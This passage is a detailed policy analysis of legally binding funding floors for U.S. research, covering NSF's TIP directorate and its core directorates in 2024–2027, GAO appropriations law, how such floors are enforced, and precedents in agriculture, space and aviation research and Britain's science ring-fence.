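In its May 2025 request for fiscal 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut the core directorates by 68 percent and TIP by 43 percent, which would have given TIP 20 cents for every dollar in the core directorates, up from 11 cents in 2024. Congress rejected the cuts and held the research account level, but NSF then divided the account so that TIP still got 20 cents for every core dollar. The match may be a coincidence, since NSF did not follow the request's proportions for individual fields. But it suggests that refusing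 to cut the total is not enough to protect the balance between TIP and the core directorates.

This evidence suggests that the administration was the main cause of the 2026 losses, but TIP also contributed. In a flat account, each dollar that NSF added to TIP was unavailable to the core directorates. As a technology directorate with a legal charter, TIP also gave officials who favored applied work an obvious place to put money. A fair upper estimate of the direct displacement since 2024 is TIP's gain of $283 million, or 33 percent of the core loss.

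TIP looks more important over a longer period. Its budget grew by $532 million between 2021 and 2026, which equals a little over half of the core directorates' loss over those years. Widder puts that loss at 17 percent, or roughly $930 million. The proportion is higher because this period includes 2023, when NSF gave TIP about half of the new money and the core directorates much smaller increases.

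Small-business programs received $252 million of TIP's $618 million in 2025, or 41 percent. Widder notes that a separate law required NSF to spend that money on them, so abolishing TIP would not have freed it for the core directorates. But the small-business requirement doesn't explain TIP's recent growth. If those programs stayed at about $252 million in 2026, the rest of TIP grew from $366 million to $649 million, an increase of 77 percent.

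When TIP was new, NSF officials defended it more generally by calling it a "horizontal" directorate, meaning that it would work across fields and its money would flow back to the other directorates. Some of the money may have flowed back, for example where TIP paid for research in computing or engineering. However, the small-business share alone kept about two-fifths of TIP's budget from going directly to university researchers. Even if all of TIP's increase since 2024 had gone back to the core directorates, they would still have been $577 million short.

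Even in TIP's best year, 2026, NSF planned to give it 24 percent of the $3.8 billion that the CHIPS and Science Act authorized for it. The rest of the agency got 56 percent of its authorized amount. ITIF, the think tank that wants a larger TIP, could argue from this that TIP was treated worse than the core directorates. That is a sound argument for giving NSF more money, but it does not justify taking the money from basic research, because the core directorates lost money they had been spending, while TIP never had the authorized money.

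### Applying the early protections to the real budgets

The 2020 bill's 15 percent floor for NSF's other directorates would have come to $135 million of TIP's $901 million in 2026, and the 10 percent floor in the 2021 Senate text would have come to $90 million. These amounts would have replaced 16 percent and 10 percent, respectively, of the $860 million loss.

Even those figures overstate how much the floors would have helped, because both floors would already have applied in 2024. Under the 15 percent floor, the core directorates would have been receiving 15 percent of $618 million, or $93 million, before the cuts began. TIP's growth would have added only $42 million under that floor and $28 million under the 10 percent floor, offsetting 5 percent and 3 percent of the loss, respectively.

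About two-thirds of the money the core lost went to parts of NSF that a floor inside TIP would not have covered. The 5 percent instruction used each directorate's own 2024 budget as its base. If NSF had followed it, the core directorates would have kept $591 million more than Widder's figures show, over four times what the 15 percent floor would have provided.

The 2020 bill's no-transfer clause would have mattered most in 2022, when TIP would have had to wait for new money instead of inheriting programs. In 2026 it would have had little effect, because NSF was dividing a new appropriation.

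The 2021 hold-harmless clause would have had a much larger effect. It would have stopped new awards when funding for the rest of NSF fell behind inflation. Because TIP has no appropriation of its own, NSF could have applied this test either to its whole budget or to what remained after subtracting the amount it planned to give TIP.

| Fiscal year | NSF total, millions of dollars | Change in total | Change without TIP | New TIP awards |
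|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2022 | 8,863 | −2.5% | −3.5% | Stopped |
| 2023 | 9,877 | +11.4% | +6.9% | Allowed |
| 2024 | 9,060 | −8.3% | −6.2% | Stopped |
| 2025 | 8,826 | −2.6% | −2.8% | Stopped |
| 2026 | 8,750 | −0.9% | −4.4% | Stopped |

Under both methods, TIP could have made new awards only in 2023. Excluding the $600 million pandemic supplement from the 2021 total would not change the result for 2022, because NSF's budget would still have grown by 4.4 percent, less than inflation. But the result for 2023 depends on that year's supplement, and if the clause had covered only regular appropriations, TIP would have made no new awards in any of the five years.

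The choice of method would have mattered more for NSF's incentives. NSF could not have saved TIP's awards by funding the core directorates well if the test covered the whole agency, since only Congress sets the total. But if the test subtracted TIP's planned amount, NSF could have kept TIP open by making it smaller. The rest of the agency had $8,208 million in 2025 and would have needed $8,454 million in 2026 to keep up with 3 percent inflation. That would have left at most $296 million for TIP, so NSF would have had to cut TIP by more than half instead of raising its budget to $901 million.

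That would have been a strong but badly targeted deterrent. In 2024, TIP took the largest cut and would also have lost its new awards. In 2026, the total fell because Congress cut education and operations by more than it added for large facilities. The clause would have stopped TIP's awards even if NSF had given every core directorate the same amount as in 2024. It would also have conflicted with the small-business law unless NSF had moved the small-business programs out of TIP or Congress had made an exception.

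Stopping TIP's awards would not have guaranteed the core directorates any money either. NSF could have put the $901 million into Integrative Activities or carried it into the next year, as it did with more than $1 billion in 2026. The clause might have blocked X-Labs, but only if NSF had kept the initiative in TIP.

The stricter 2020 version, which denied the TIP directorate an appropriation in a bad year, might have had no effect. Unless Congress had given TIP its own account, NSF could have kept funding it from the research account and argued that it was complying.

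### The request for 2027

The administration proposed much deeper cuts for fiscal 2027. NSF's request is for $3.96 billion in regular appropriations, 55 percent less than in 2025. The core directorates would lose 67 percent and TIP 43 percent. NSF expects to fund 7 percent of research grant proposals under the request, down from 18 percent in 2025, and expects the number of research grants to fall from 5,800 to 2,100. A hold-harmless clause would stop TIP's new awards under this request or the House's $7 billion bill, and probably even under the Senate's $8.83 billion bill, which gives NSF an increase of less than 1 percent.

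NSF would close the social sciences directorate and move the continuing grants that fit the administration's priorities to other parts of the agency. Widder points out that this directorate has no charter in law, whereas TIP does. The contrast supports his view that a charter makes a program harder to remove, though the administration still proposed cutting TIP's budget by more than 40%.

The dollar floor for logistics in Antarctica has not changed. NSF's 2024 and 2025 plans gave this work $109.31 million, and the proposed text for 2027 reserves at least that much. The administration evidently wanted to protect the work, since it wrote the minimum into its own proposal and would cut polar programs by only 13 percent. The floor therefore survived a budget cut of more than half, but under officials who had no wish to get around it.

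## Which minimum shares an agency can be made to obey

In 2026, NSF cut several core directorates by far more than the 5 percent limit Congress had set. It probably broke no law, because Congress put that limit in the explanatory statement accompanying the appropriations act, not in the act itself. Congress did write into the act a minimum of $118.8 million for logistics in Antarctica, so NSF could not lawfully have spent that money on anything else.

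### Why report language does not bind

The distinction comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and rules on how they may use their money. GAO's manual, *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), states that an instruction in a committee report or in an agency's own budget request has no legal force unless Congress incorporates it into the appropriations act or another statute.

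The leading decision is GAO's October 1975 rejection of a protest over a Navy fighter aircraft. For fiscal 1975, Congress gave the Navy a lump sum of slightly more than $3 billion for research and development. In the conference report, which explained the agreement between the two chambers, lawmakers set aside $20 million for a new fighter on condition that the Navy adapt the model the Air Force had selected. The Navy instead chose a McDonnell Douglas design that, as it conceded, did not derive from the Air Force's aircraft. LTV Aerospace, a rival company, protested that the choice was illegal. GAO disagreed, reasoning that Congress uses explicit statutory words when it wants to bind an agency, so a lump sum without them implies that Congress meant to leave the agency free.

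GAO also warned that agencies ignore committee reports "at the peril of strained relations with the Congress." *F-18 Navy Air Combat Fighter* (1976), the transcript of a special Senate Appropriations Committee hearing held three weeks after the decision, shows that strain. Senator Daniel Inouye complained that the Navy had ended up with essentially the aircraft it had wanted before Congress intervened, and Senator Barry Goldwater urged the committee not to let the program proceed as planned. Congress could still have refused to fund full-scale development, but it did not, and the aircraft entered service as the F/A-18.

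Commanding language in a report does not by itself bind an agency. Nextgov's *Can Congress direct who wins a contract?* (1998) quotes a 1982 letter in which GAO told a congressman that agencies need not follow report statements, "even if expressed as 'directives,'" unless the statements relate to the words of the statute.

A minimum also binds an agency only to the level of detail in the law itself. In 1976, GAO considered an act that reserved $244.3 million for a class of nuclear-powered frigates. In their reports, congressional committees assigned $152 million of this to one ship and the rest to the next, but GAO held that the Navy could legally spend the whole sum on the first ship. A minimum for AI safety research would likewise let an agency spend all of the money on one topic in that field.

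### Where Congress or an agency can write a floor

| Location of the floor | Legal force | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not less than" wording in an appropriation | Binding | As long as that appropriation | Antarctic logistics |
| Percentage in an authorizing law | Binding on money appropriated under that law, unless a later law overrides it | Until it expires or Congress changes it | Small-business research programs |
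| Report language that the act adopts | Binding | As long as that appropriation | NSF's education programs |
| Report language alone | Political only | Until the committees lose interest | The 5 percent instruction |
| Agency policy or budget plan | None against the agency itself | Until the agency changes it | NSF's planned split among directorates |

Congress already uses percentage floors in appropriations. Section 533 of *Public Law 119–74* (2026), which funded NSF for fiscal 2026, reserves at least 10 percent of certain economic development grants for "persistent poverty counties," where at least 20 percent of the population has lived in poverty over the past 30 years. The section specifies the census data and poverty estimates that determine which counties qualify, so an outsider can check compliance. Agencies decide for themselves which of their research counts as basic, and no comparable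 outside measure exists.

A floor in an authorizing law can have the same force. According to GAO's manual, when an agency receives a lump sum under an authorization, the restrictions in that authorization apply as if Congress had repeated them in the appropriation. Such a floor can last for years without a new vote, but it can also lapse. Zhang (2026) reported in *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts* that the small-business research programs had lapsed by the time Congress settled the 2026 budget. Appropriators used explanatory reports to let NASA and the Energy Department keep funding the programs, but the law no longer required them to do so.

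An agency's own promise is the weakest protection. GAO ruled in 1937 that the amounts in an agency's budget estimates do not bind its officers. OMB's apportionments are binding, and officials can face penalties for exceeding them. But OMB works for the president and can rewrite an apportionment, so a floor set in one would protect research only when the agency wanted to cut it and the White House did not.

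### The status of the 5 percent instruction

Science organizations described the 2026 instruction in incompatible ways. The American Educational Research Association (AERA) stated in *FY 2026 Appropriations Packages Advanced for Federal Education Research Agencies* (2026) that the legislation "includes language codifying the accompanying explanatory statement." Zhang reported that the bill would prohibit NSF from cutting any directorate by more than 5 percent. COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) called the instruction report language and a message about what Congress intended.

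The text of the act supports COSSA. House and Senate leaders negotiated the bill without a formal conference, so Section 4 gives their explanatory statement the same effect on the allocation of funds "as if it were a joint explanatory statement of a committee of conference." GAO considered that kind of statement in the LTV case and concluded that it did not bind the Navy.

AERA could reply that section 4 mentions the allocation of funds, so Congress must have meant it to have some effect. But if the section made the whole statement binding, Congress would not have needed to adopt particular tables elsewhere in the same act. It adopted one for NSF's education account, where each program must receive "not less than" the amount in the table. Similar clauses cover most of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's operating budget and a set of local projects at the National Institute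 of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the paragraph for NSF's research account, Congress adopted no table and mentioned no directorate.

This gives education programs a protection that biology lacks. According to AERA, the explanatory statement provides $55 million for the Advancing Informal STEM Learning program, which NSF had recently merged into a broader one. Because the act adopts the education table, NSF must spend at least that much on the program's purpose. A briefing slide in the National Academies' *2026 CJS Summary and Hidden Gems* (2026) correctly states that "portions" of the explanatory statement "have force of law."

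According to AERA, the Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm, used to receive money for separate lines such as statistics, but the law did not set those amounts. In 2025, under a stopgap law that covered the whole year, the administration treated all of the institute's money as unallocated, except the line for assessment. Negotiators therefore wrote the 2026 education bill so that its text adopts the figures in a named column of the explanatory statement. NSF's supporters could ask for the same wording for the directorates.

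The minimum for AI research has a similar weakness. Zhang reported that the 2026 package included at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work. The act's paragraph for NIST's research account contains no such minimum, so the $55 million also appears to rest on the explanatory statement.

### The limits on moving money

Under the act, NSF may move no more than 5 percent of any appropriation to another account, and transfers may not enlarge any account by more than 10 percent. NSF could therefore take at most $46.9 million from the education account. The limit did not protect biology, because biology shares an account with TIP.

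Section 505 requires NSF to notify the appropriations committees 30 days before it cuts a program within an account by 5 percent through a reprogramming, which is a shift from the existing plan. NSF does not need the committees' approval, and the section does not specify which plan to measure the shift against. If NSF makes the cuts in its first spending plan of the year, it can argue that it has reprogrammed nothing. Congress closed this gap for NASA by treating its spending plan as a reprogramming, so NASA must give notice before it acts on the plan. The act contains no such rule for NSF.

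Section 528 requires NSF to send the committees a signed spending plan within 45 days of enactment, so the plan was due on March 9, 2026. The plan that governs OMB's release of the research money dates from June 12. Congress set no penalty for missing the deadline.

### Who can enforce a floor

The appropriations committees can act fastest. They can question officials, cut the agency's next budget or turn ignored report language into law. Allen Schick, a budget scholar quoted in GAO's manual, thought that report language gets its force because "the next appropriations cycle is always less than one year away." But the threat of a cut works only if the agency wants more money. Binding wording in the next act is a better response than a cut, because the administration itself wanted a much smaller NSF in 2027. The prospect of a cut was therefore unlikely to deter it, and a punitive cut would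 have hurt the researchers the committees wanted to protect.

GAO can decide whether an agency has broken the law, but it cannot order it to comply. Its opinions still carry some risk for officials because a minimum for one purpose also caps spending on everything else. The Antarctic minimum left at most $7,057.7 million of NSF's research account for other purposes. If NSF committed more than that to them, it would exceed the money legally available and could violate the Antideficiency Act, which prohibits overspending and includes criminal penalties. Breaching the 5 percent instruction carries no such risk.

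Inspectors general can examine whether an agency counted the right awards toward a floor. In section 513, Congress told the inspectors general of NSF and several other agencies to audit grants and contracts, and told the agencies to publish the results. But these duties begin only after the director of OMB makes a determination about uniform ethics rules. NSF's inspector general can still audit under its general powers, but an audit only produces findings that someone else must act on.

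Courts can issue orders, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that they generally cannot review how an agency divides a lump sum. The Indian Health Service had ended a program for Indian children in the Southwest and used the money for a nationwide program. It had repeatedly told Congress about the regional program, but no appropriations act had ever mentioned it. The justices held unanimously that courts could not review the decision, because a lump sum gives a judge no standard for evaluating how the agency divided it. They endorsed GAO's LTV rule as "a fundamental principle of appropriations law." Two years earlier, a federal trial court in Hawaii had enforced an earmark that appeared only in legislative history, but GAO considers the question settled.

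Vague wording would not help a plaintiff much either. The 2026 instruction was for NSF to distribute money "equitably" among the directorates. In *International Union v. Donovan* (1984), a federal appeals court refused to make an agency distribute a lump sum reasonably and upheld its decision to give one authorized program nothing. Clear statutory criteria can change the result. In *Ramah Navajo School Board v. Babbitt* (1996), the same court found the underlying law detailed enough to judge how the government had divided a limited sum among tribal contractors, and it ruled that the method violated that law. A floor with a stated percentage, base and definition would give a court similar criteria to apply.

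A plaintiff would still need standing, the right to bring the case, which generally requires showing a personal injury that the breach caused and that a court could remedy. A biologist whose proposal NSF rejected would struggle to show that a larger biology budget would have paid for it, since NSF turns down most proposals. A researcher whose award NSF staff recommended and then withdrew, as they did in June 2026, would have a better claim to standing, as would a laboratory that the law named as the recipient. A floor for an entire field spreads its benefits over thousands of people, which makes it hard to find one who can prove a loss.

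Researchers with signed agreements have a different kind of claim. In *Cherokee Nation of Oklahoma v. Leavitt* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the government had to honor its contracts with tribes even if it had allocated unrestricted money to other needs. That principle protects commitments an agency has already made, but it doesn't guarantee a field a share of future awards. Even existing grants can be hard to defend. In August 2025, the Supreme Court indicated in an emergency order that challenges to terminated National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money and rarely orders an agency to resume a program.

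### How an administration can defeat a floor by not spending

An agency can obey the ceiling on everything else and still leave the money for the protected purpose unspent. For example, NSF could commit $7,057.7 million to other work and nothing to Antarctic logistics without overspending. The main law against this is the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which Congress passed after President Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars it had appropriated.

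The 1974 act allows a president to delay spending for a few reasons, such as preparing for contingencies or capturing savings, but not because the president dislikes the program. A president who wants to cancel funding must ask Congress for a rescission, a law that takes the money back. The administration may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session, and must release it if Congress does not agree.

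According to GAO's manual, however, an agency moving money between programs may usually give an optional program nothing if it spends the lump sum on other authorized purposes. NSF therefore probably did not impound money when it moved funds from biology to other research. The $1 billion or more that NSF carried into fiscal 2027 is harder to judge. Carrying money over is not unlawful in itself, but its legality depends partly on why NSF delayed spending it.

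If a president requests a rescission less than 45 days before the money expires, the administration can use the 45-day period to withhold the money until it expires, even if Congress ignores the request. GAO has long maintained that the act does not permit this. President Trump tried it at the end of August 2025 with $4.9 billion in foreign aid, and a district judge ordered the administration to spend the money. On September 26, four days before the fiscal year ended, the Supreme Court allowed the administration to keep withholding about $4 billion.

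The court's short order was preliminary. The majority thought the government had made a sufficient early showing that the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 prevented aid groups from suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging agency decisions. It also gave weight to the president's conduct of foreign affairs, which would matter much less for domestic research. Three justices dissented. If the court eventually adopts the majority's argument about the Impoundment Control Act in full, even a researcher with standing could lose because that act leaves enforcement to someone else.

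The head of GAO may sue to release withheld money but must first notify Congress and wait 25 days while it is in session. If the request comes at the end of August, the wait ends about a week before the money expires. GAO filed only one such suit in the act's first 50 years, in 1975, and the case ended without a ruling on the merits after the administration released the money.

GAO also concluded in August 2025 that NIH had unlawfully withheld grant money earlier that year. The finding concerned research money generally, not a particular floor, but the same analysis would cover a minimum that an agency refused to spend. However, the research money that NSF carried past September 2026 expires a year later, so a rescission request after mid-August 2027 could still keep it from being spent before then.

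Even a separate account did not protect NSF's facilities budget in 2025. Congress had designated the entire $234 million appropriation as emergency spending, which required the president's agreement. The Congressional Research Service reports that President Trump found the money was not for emergency needs and canceled it. Leading Senate appropriators argued that this was illegal, according to Zhang. AIP's *FY2026 National Science Foundation* (2026), a budget tracker, kept the amount in NSF's total while the outcome was uncertain. Whether or not the cancellation was legal, a floor is safer in regular appropriations, where the money does not depend on such a designation.

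### What a later Congress can do

No floor binds a later Congress. A minimum in an appropriation lapses unless the next appropriation repeats it, and a sentence in an unrelated spending bill can override a minimum in an authorizing law. For example, an older law required attorneys to make up at least 60 percent of the governing bodies of legal aid groups that received federal money. In the 2026 act, Congress replaced "60 percent" with "33 percent" for the purposes of that act, without repealing the older law.

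Congress can also take back money it has promised years ahead. It used to fund public broadcasting two years in advance to shield stations from political pressure. In July 2025, it canceled $1.1 billion of that money at the president's request, under a procedure in the Impoundment Control Act that lets the Senate act by a simple majority.

Congress can weaken a protection without mentioning it, by changing the accounts. AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) reports that the committee voted 32 to 28 in May for a bill that would merge NSF's education account into its research account. The 5 percent limit on transfers would no longer protect education, because NSF could cut education programs without moving money to another account.

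## Earlier legal minimums for basic and long-term research in agriculture, space and aviation

Congress has also set minimum percentages for research in permanent laws covering programs outside NSF. The floors for space station research (2005), farm research (2008) and aviation research (in stages, most recently in 2018) are all still in force, but their effect on the research has been limited. By the farm agency's figures, fundamental research received 60 percent of the program's grant money in 2009 and about a third in 2021, yet the agency may have complied with the law in both years.

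### Farm research

The Agriculture Department began awarding research grants by open competition in 1977, through an office that Congress set up to support fundamental research. These grants made up only about 5 percent of the department's research spending, according to the National Research Council's 2014 review, *Spurring Innovation in Food and Agriculture*. In the 2008 Farm Bill, Congress replaced that office's successor with the Agriculture and Food Research Initiative (AFRI). AFRI also funds education and extension, which brings research results to farmers and other users. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA), a grant-making agency in the department, runs AFRI.

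In the text reprinted by the National Academies Press, the law requires at least 60 percent of the "funds allocated for research activities" to go to fundamental research and at least 40 percent to applied research. Because these minimums add up to 100 percent, they fix the split and protect both kinds of research equally. NIFA would break the rule by spending either 59 or 61 percent on fundamental research.

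Congress set another minimum within the 60 percent for fundamental research, requiring that at least 30 percent of that money go to teams from several disciplines. This requirement probably changed nothing. Single-discipline projects received $54.8 million of AFRI's awards in 2009, and even if all of them were fundamental, multidisciplinary teams still got 48 percent of the fundamental money.

The base excludes education and extension, so NIFA can reduce the protected amount by spending more on them. NIFA could also count "integrated" grants, which usually combine research with education or extension, as research money in full, in part or not at all.

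NIFA's own plans put the most pressure on the floor. In 2010, the agency reorganized AFRI around five societal challenges, including climate change and childhood obesity, and began making large multiyear grants to big teams. Managers expected Congress to raise AFRI's funding to the authorized $700 million a year, but AFRI received only about $276 million in 2013. Part of each new appropriation was already committed to the large grants, which left less for the smaller projects that researchers propose themselves.

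Fixed commitments are harder to reconcile with a percentage floor when the budget is smaller. Suppose NIFA had promised $120 million a year to large applied projects. That would be 17 percent of a $700 million budget but 43 percent of a $276 million one. Under the smaller budget, the promise would use up the entire applied share before the agency funded any other applied work.

The National Research Council concluded in 2014 that AFRI had shifted toward applied science "at the expense of fundamental research," and told NIFA to move back toward the legal proportions. It also found that topics in AFRI's "foundational" program, which funds both fundamental and applied research despite its name, had become narrower and more applied. The committee recommended ending the challenge program and considering an end to the big team grants. Large grants continued in another form, and in 2021 seven projects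 on sustainable agricultural systems received $67 million, about a sixth of the money NIFA awarded from that year's appropriation.

NIFA's *Agriculture and Food Research Initiative 2009 Annual Synopsis* and its *Agriculture and Food Research Initiative (AFRI) FY 2021-2022 Annual Review* (2023) give the actual split. NIFA paid for the 2021 round of applications with money from two fiscal years and reports each year separately.

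| | 2009 | 2021 round, 2021 money | 2021 round, 2022 money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fundamental research, millions of dollars | 105.7 | 134.7 | 35.0 |
| Applied research, millions of dollars | 70.7 | 158.2 | 31.1 |
| Fundamental as a percentage of the two combined | 60 | 46 | 53 |
| Fundamental as a percentage of all awards | 60 | 33 | 50 |
| Fundamental as a percentage of research-only grants | 88 | 60 | 61 |

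The last row assumes that all of the fundamental research money went to research-only grants, not to integrated ones.

In 2009, AFRI's first year of awards, the split was 59.9 to 40.1. That is close enough to the legal figures to suggest that officials were aiming for them, either in choosing the grants or in classifying them. They applied the split to every award, including $4.3 million in awards solely for education and extension, although the law counts only research.

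By the same method, the fundamental share of the 2021 money was 46 percent, leaving it $41 million short of the floor. NIFA classified $292.9 million of the $359.7 million in grants with any research component. Even if all the unclassified money was fundamental, the share would be 56 percent, still below the floor. On this reading of the law, NIFA breached it.

The answer reverses if "research activities" means research-only grants, because fundamental research got 60.4 percent of that money in 2021 and 60.6 percent in 2022. Two results so close to the minimum suggest that NIFA may check its compliance this way, though it does not explain its method. In that case the minimum does not cover integrated grants, which received more than a third of the program's 2021 money, and if NIFA kept expanding them, the minimum would protect a shrinking part of the program.

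Applicants are the first to classify their projects. In a workshop for grant writers, Jones (2026) lists "Fundamental Research" and "Applied Research" among the project types for AFRI proposals. The law defines both terms, but the National Research Council describes them as parts of a continuum with no clear line between them. Its committee did not check the labels against the projects because it lacked the time and money. NIFA's use of the term "mission-linked" has also changed. In the 2009 report it describes applied research, but in the 2021–2022 table it describes fundamental research. This may be a layout error in the table, but if NIFA intended it, the fundamental category has become broader.

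AFRI's funding for fundamental research rose 27 percent between 2009 and 2021, about as much as consumer prices. Its total appropriation grew 116 percent over the same period, from $201.5 million to $435 million. The floor may have helped fundamental research keep its purchasing power, but nearly all of AFRI's growth after inflation went to other work.

Congress has not intervened. It renewed AFRI in the 2014 and 2018 farm bills, and according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal law, the 60/40 rule was still in the U.S. Code in April 2026. Jones notes that the 2018 farm bill expired in 2023 and that Congress has extended it every year since. AFRI's funding remains well below its authorized level. It was $445.2 million in 2024, according to NIFA's *Agriculture and Food Research Initiative (AFRI)*.

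### Space station research

NASA's floor dates from a dispute over the purpose of the International Space Station. In 2004, President George W. Bush directed the agency to send astronauts back to the Moon, and NASA began to cut station research that did not serve that goal. SpaceRef, a space news site, complained that NASA gave "only vague answers" about how it chose the cuts. Senators wanted broader research. According to NASA Watch's *The Senate Speaks Clearly on The Value of a Fully Functional ISS*, Senator Bill Nelson of Florida said the 2005 NASA authorization bill called for using the station for "basic science as well as exploration science."

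Congress made that a general policy in *Public Law 109–155* (2005). The law also requires NASA to allocate at least 15 percent of the funds budgeted for space station research to life and microgravity science "not directly related to supporting the human exploration program." Microgravity science studies how things such as fluids, flames and cells behave in near weightlessness.

The word "directly" gives NASA room to choose which studies count toward the minimum. A study of why bones weaken in orbit might answer a basic question in biology, but it also helps NASA prepare astronauts for a long flight. Research on the ground and on uncrewed satellites also counts toward the 15 percent, so NASA could meet the minimum without flying any nonexploration experiments on the station.

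A bigger weakness is that the 15 percent minimum is a share of the station research budget, which NASA itself proposes. Suppose NASA budgets $200 million for station research, including $120 million for research with no direct connection to exploration. It then cuts the total to $100 million and gives the unconnected research $15 million. NASA would still meet the minimum, even though that research had lost 88 percent of its money.

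In 2011, six years after Congress passed the floor, the National Academies reported a steep fall in NASA's life and physical sciences budget. NASA could have complied with the floor throughout that fall. It is hard to establish whether it did, because the section is one sentence long and does not require NASA to report the percentage. Supporters of this research needed a dollar floor or a minimum share of NASA's whole budget, because either would have limited the damage from a cut to station research as a whole, which was the larger danger in 2005.

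Experiments on the station also need crew time as well as money, and astronauts' working hours are limited. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress directed NASA to set priorities for crew time and resources on the station, according to a note on GovInfo. The first priority is the Human Research Program, which studies risks to astronauts' health. Congress left the 15 percent floor in place, but NASA can follow both rules by funding basic research and giving it little time in orbit.

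### Aviation research

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft and runs air traffic control, so it has reason to prefer research it can use soon. Decades ago, Congress reserved part of the agency's research money for longer projects, and it later added a minimum for safety. According to OpenJurist's copy of *49 U.S.C. § 48102*, current law requires at least 70 percent of the amount appropriated to go to safety research and development and at least 15 percent to long-term research.

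The 15 percent rule is the older of the two. A 2015 copy of the law on Justia, a legal information site, includes it but no safety minimum. Congress added the 70 percent safety minimum in 2018, and in the same amendment repealed a third minimum, which had reserved 3 percent for research grants, mainly to universities.

Both FAA minimums are shares of the amount that Congress appropriates for civil aviation research from the Airport and Airway Trust Fund, which gets much of its money from taxes on airline tickets. This base is harder for the agency to lower than NASA's, because FAA cannot reduce it by rewriting its own budget. But research money from other parts of the Treasury does not count toward the base, so Congress could increase FAA's research funding without raising either minimum.

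The section does not stop the FAA from counting one project toward both minimums. Out of $100 million, the agency could meet both by spending $15 million on long-term safety research and $55 million on short-term safety work. It could spend the remaining $30 million as it liked, and would not have to fund long-term research on any other subject. If the law prohibited double counting, only $15 million would be left to spend freely.

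Section 48102 does not define "safety" or "long-term," and the effect of the 70 percent rule depends heavily on what counts as safety. The section still lists the programs that Congress authorized for fiscal 2007, which total $356.3 million. Programs with "safety" in their names account for 29 percent of that amount, and human factors and aviation medicine account for another 8 percent. The largest item, at 28 percent, is a research center that works mainly on air traffic systems. If the FAA counted all of these as safety research, the safety share would rise from 29 to 65 percent without any change in the work.

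Congress also barred FAA from moving more than 10 percent of the amount authorized for a category of projects into or out of that category unless the agency explains the move to four committees and waits up to 30 days. The law used to list an amount for each category. Since fiscal 2009, Congress has authorized only a total for each year, so the section no longer contains the amounts needed to calculate the 10 percent.

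The same change in the law makes it hard to compare the minimum in dollars over time. The authorized total fell from $356.3 million in 2007 to $171 million in 2009, perhaps partly because the later figure covers fewer programs. If Congress had appropriated the full amounts, the minimum for long-term research would have fallen from $53.4 million to $25.7 million, although the percentage stayed the same. Appropriating the full $345 million authorized for 2028 would raise the minimum to $51.8 million.

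The FAA must send Congress a national aviation research plan every year. The section also requires a report on actual spending within 60 days of the end of the fiscal year, but only for airport capacity, not for the safety and long-term shares. To check those shares, a member of Congress would have to work out both from the agency's project list and would need a definition that the section does not provide.

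### Britain's protected science budget

The British government tried something closer to a dollar floor in October 2010, when it was cutting most public spending. The finance minister, George Osborne, promised to hold the science budget at £4.6 billion a year for four years, a protection known in Britain as a ring-fence. Ministers set this amount as a spending decision, not a legal minimum, but it covered nearly all of the government's general support for research.

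Inflation reduced the value of the frozen budget from the start. BBC News' *Q&A* reported a Treasury estimate that the budget would lose just under 10 percent of its value over the four years. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, an advocacy group, cited an estimate of 14.4 percent and warned that the true loss could be greater, because research costs can rise faster than other prices. In the United States in 2010, for example, general prices rose by 0.8 percent and the cost of biomedical research by 2.8 percent.

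Ministers had also changed what the science budget included. The science minister, David Willetts, said the ring-fence included research funding for English universities for the first time, according to The Engineer's *Science minister announces funding plans*. The government left money for large facilities outside the ring-fence. PraxisAuril's *Spending review spares science budget from deep cuts* put that money at £1.4 billion and reported that officials expected to cut it by about half.

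The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Public Funding of UK Science and Engineering* (2011) therefore recalculated the budget using the pre-2010 definition. By that definition, the budget immediately fell by £200 million, or 4.8 percent, and fell by 12 percent over the whole period, before adjusting for inflation. These percentages imply that the old budget was about £4.2 billion and lost about £500 million. The government could keep its promise about the new total even if funding under the old definition fell.

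The guarantee was still worth having. The campaign welcomed it because other departments could not take the money, and because any savings that research bodies made would stay in science. The government expected £324 million of efficiency savings from within the budget. Richard Jones, who was responsible for research at the University of Sheffield, told Chemistry World that the ring-fence was important "because it means you can plan for the future." An American agency that learns its budget four months into the year cannot plan as easily.

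The government later conceded that a fixed cash amount was not enough. In 2015, Osborne promised to protect science spending in real terms and to add £500 million by the end of the decade, partly to make up for past inflation, according to The Independent. A dollar floor for American research would also need to rise with inflation, either through an adjustment every few years or automatically by formula.

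### What would have happened without the guarantees

These histories show how a floor can become ineffective, but they are much weaker evidence of how much research the floors saved. The 60/40 rule applied to AFRI from the beginning, so there is no period without the rule to compare. The program AFRI replaced is not a close comparison because it had narrower duties and no large challenge grants. Without the rule, NIFA might have cut fundamental research much further, or it might have funded the same projects and classified them differently.

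Congress also tends to write floors for research that is already at risk. NASA was cutting basic research on the space station before the 2005 law, so any further decline afterward could reflect the same pressure rather than an ineffective rule. This record includes no cases in which the agency never threatened the research and nobody asked for a floor.

The 2018 change to the aviation law offers a better test, because on the same day Congress created a large floor for safety and repealed a small one for research grants at the same agency. An auditor could apply a single definition of safety to FAA's projects from several years before and after 2018. If the safety share rose under that definition, the floor probably shifted money to safety, but if it rose only in FAA's own reports, the agency had relabeled its projects. The grants' share of the budget after the repeal would give some idea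 of how much the 3 percent rule had protected them.

Britain provides a rough comparison between protected and unprotected money. Ministers froze the budget inside the ring-fence and planned to cut spending on large facilities outside it by about half. But they also chose what to protect, and might have spared grants and university funding without a ring-fence. A government can also postpone a new laboratory more easily than it can stop paying researchers. The gap between a freeze and a 50 percent cut is therefore best read as an upper limit on the ring-fence's effect.

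## Earlier minimums for research on ethics and risks in genomics and nanotechnology

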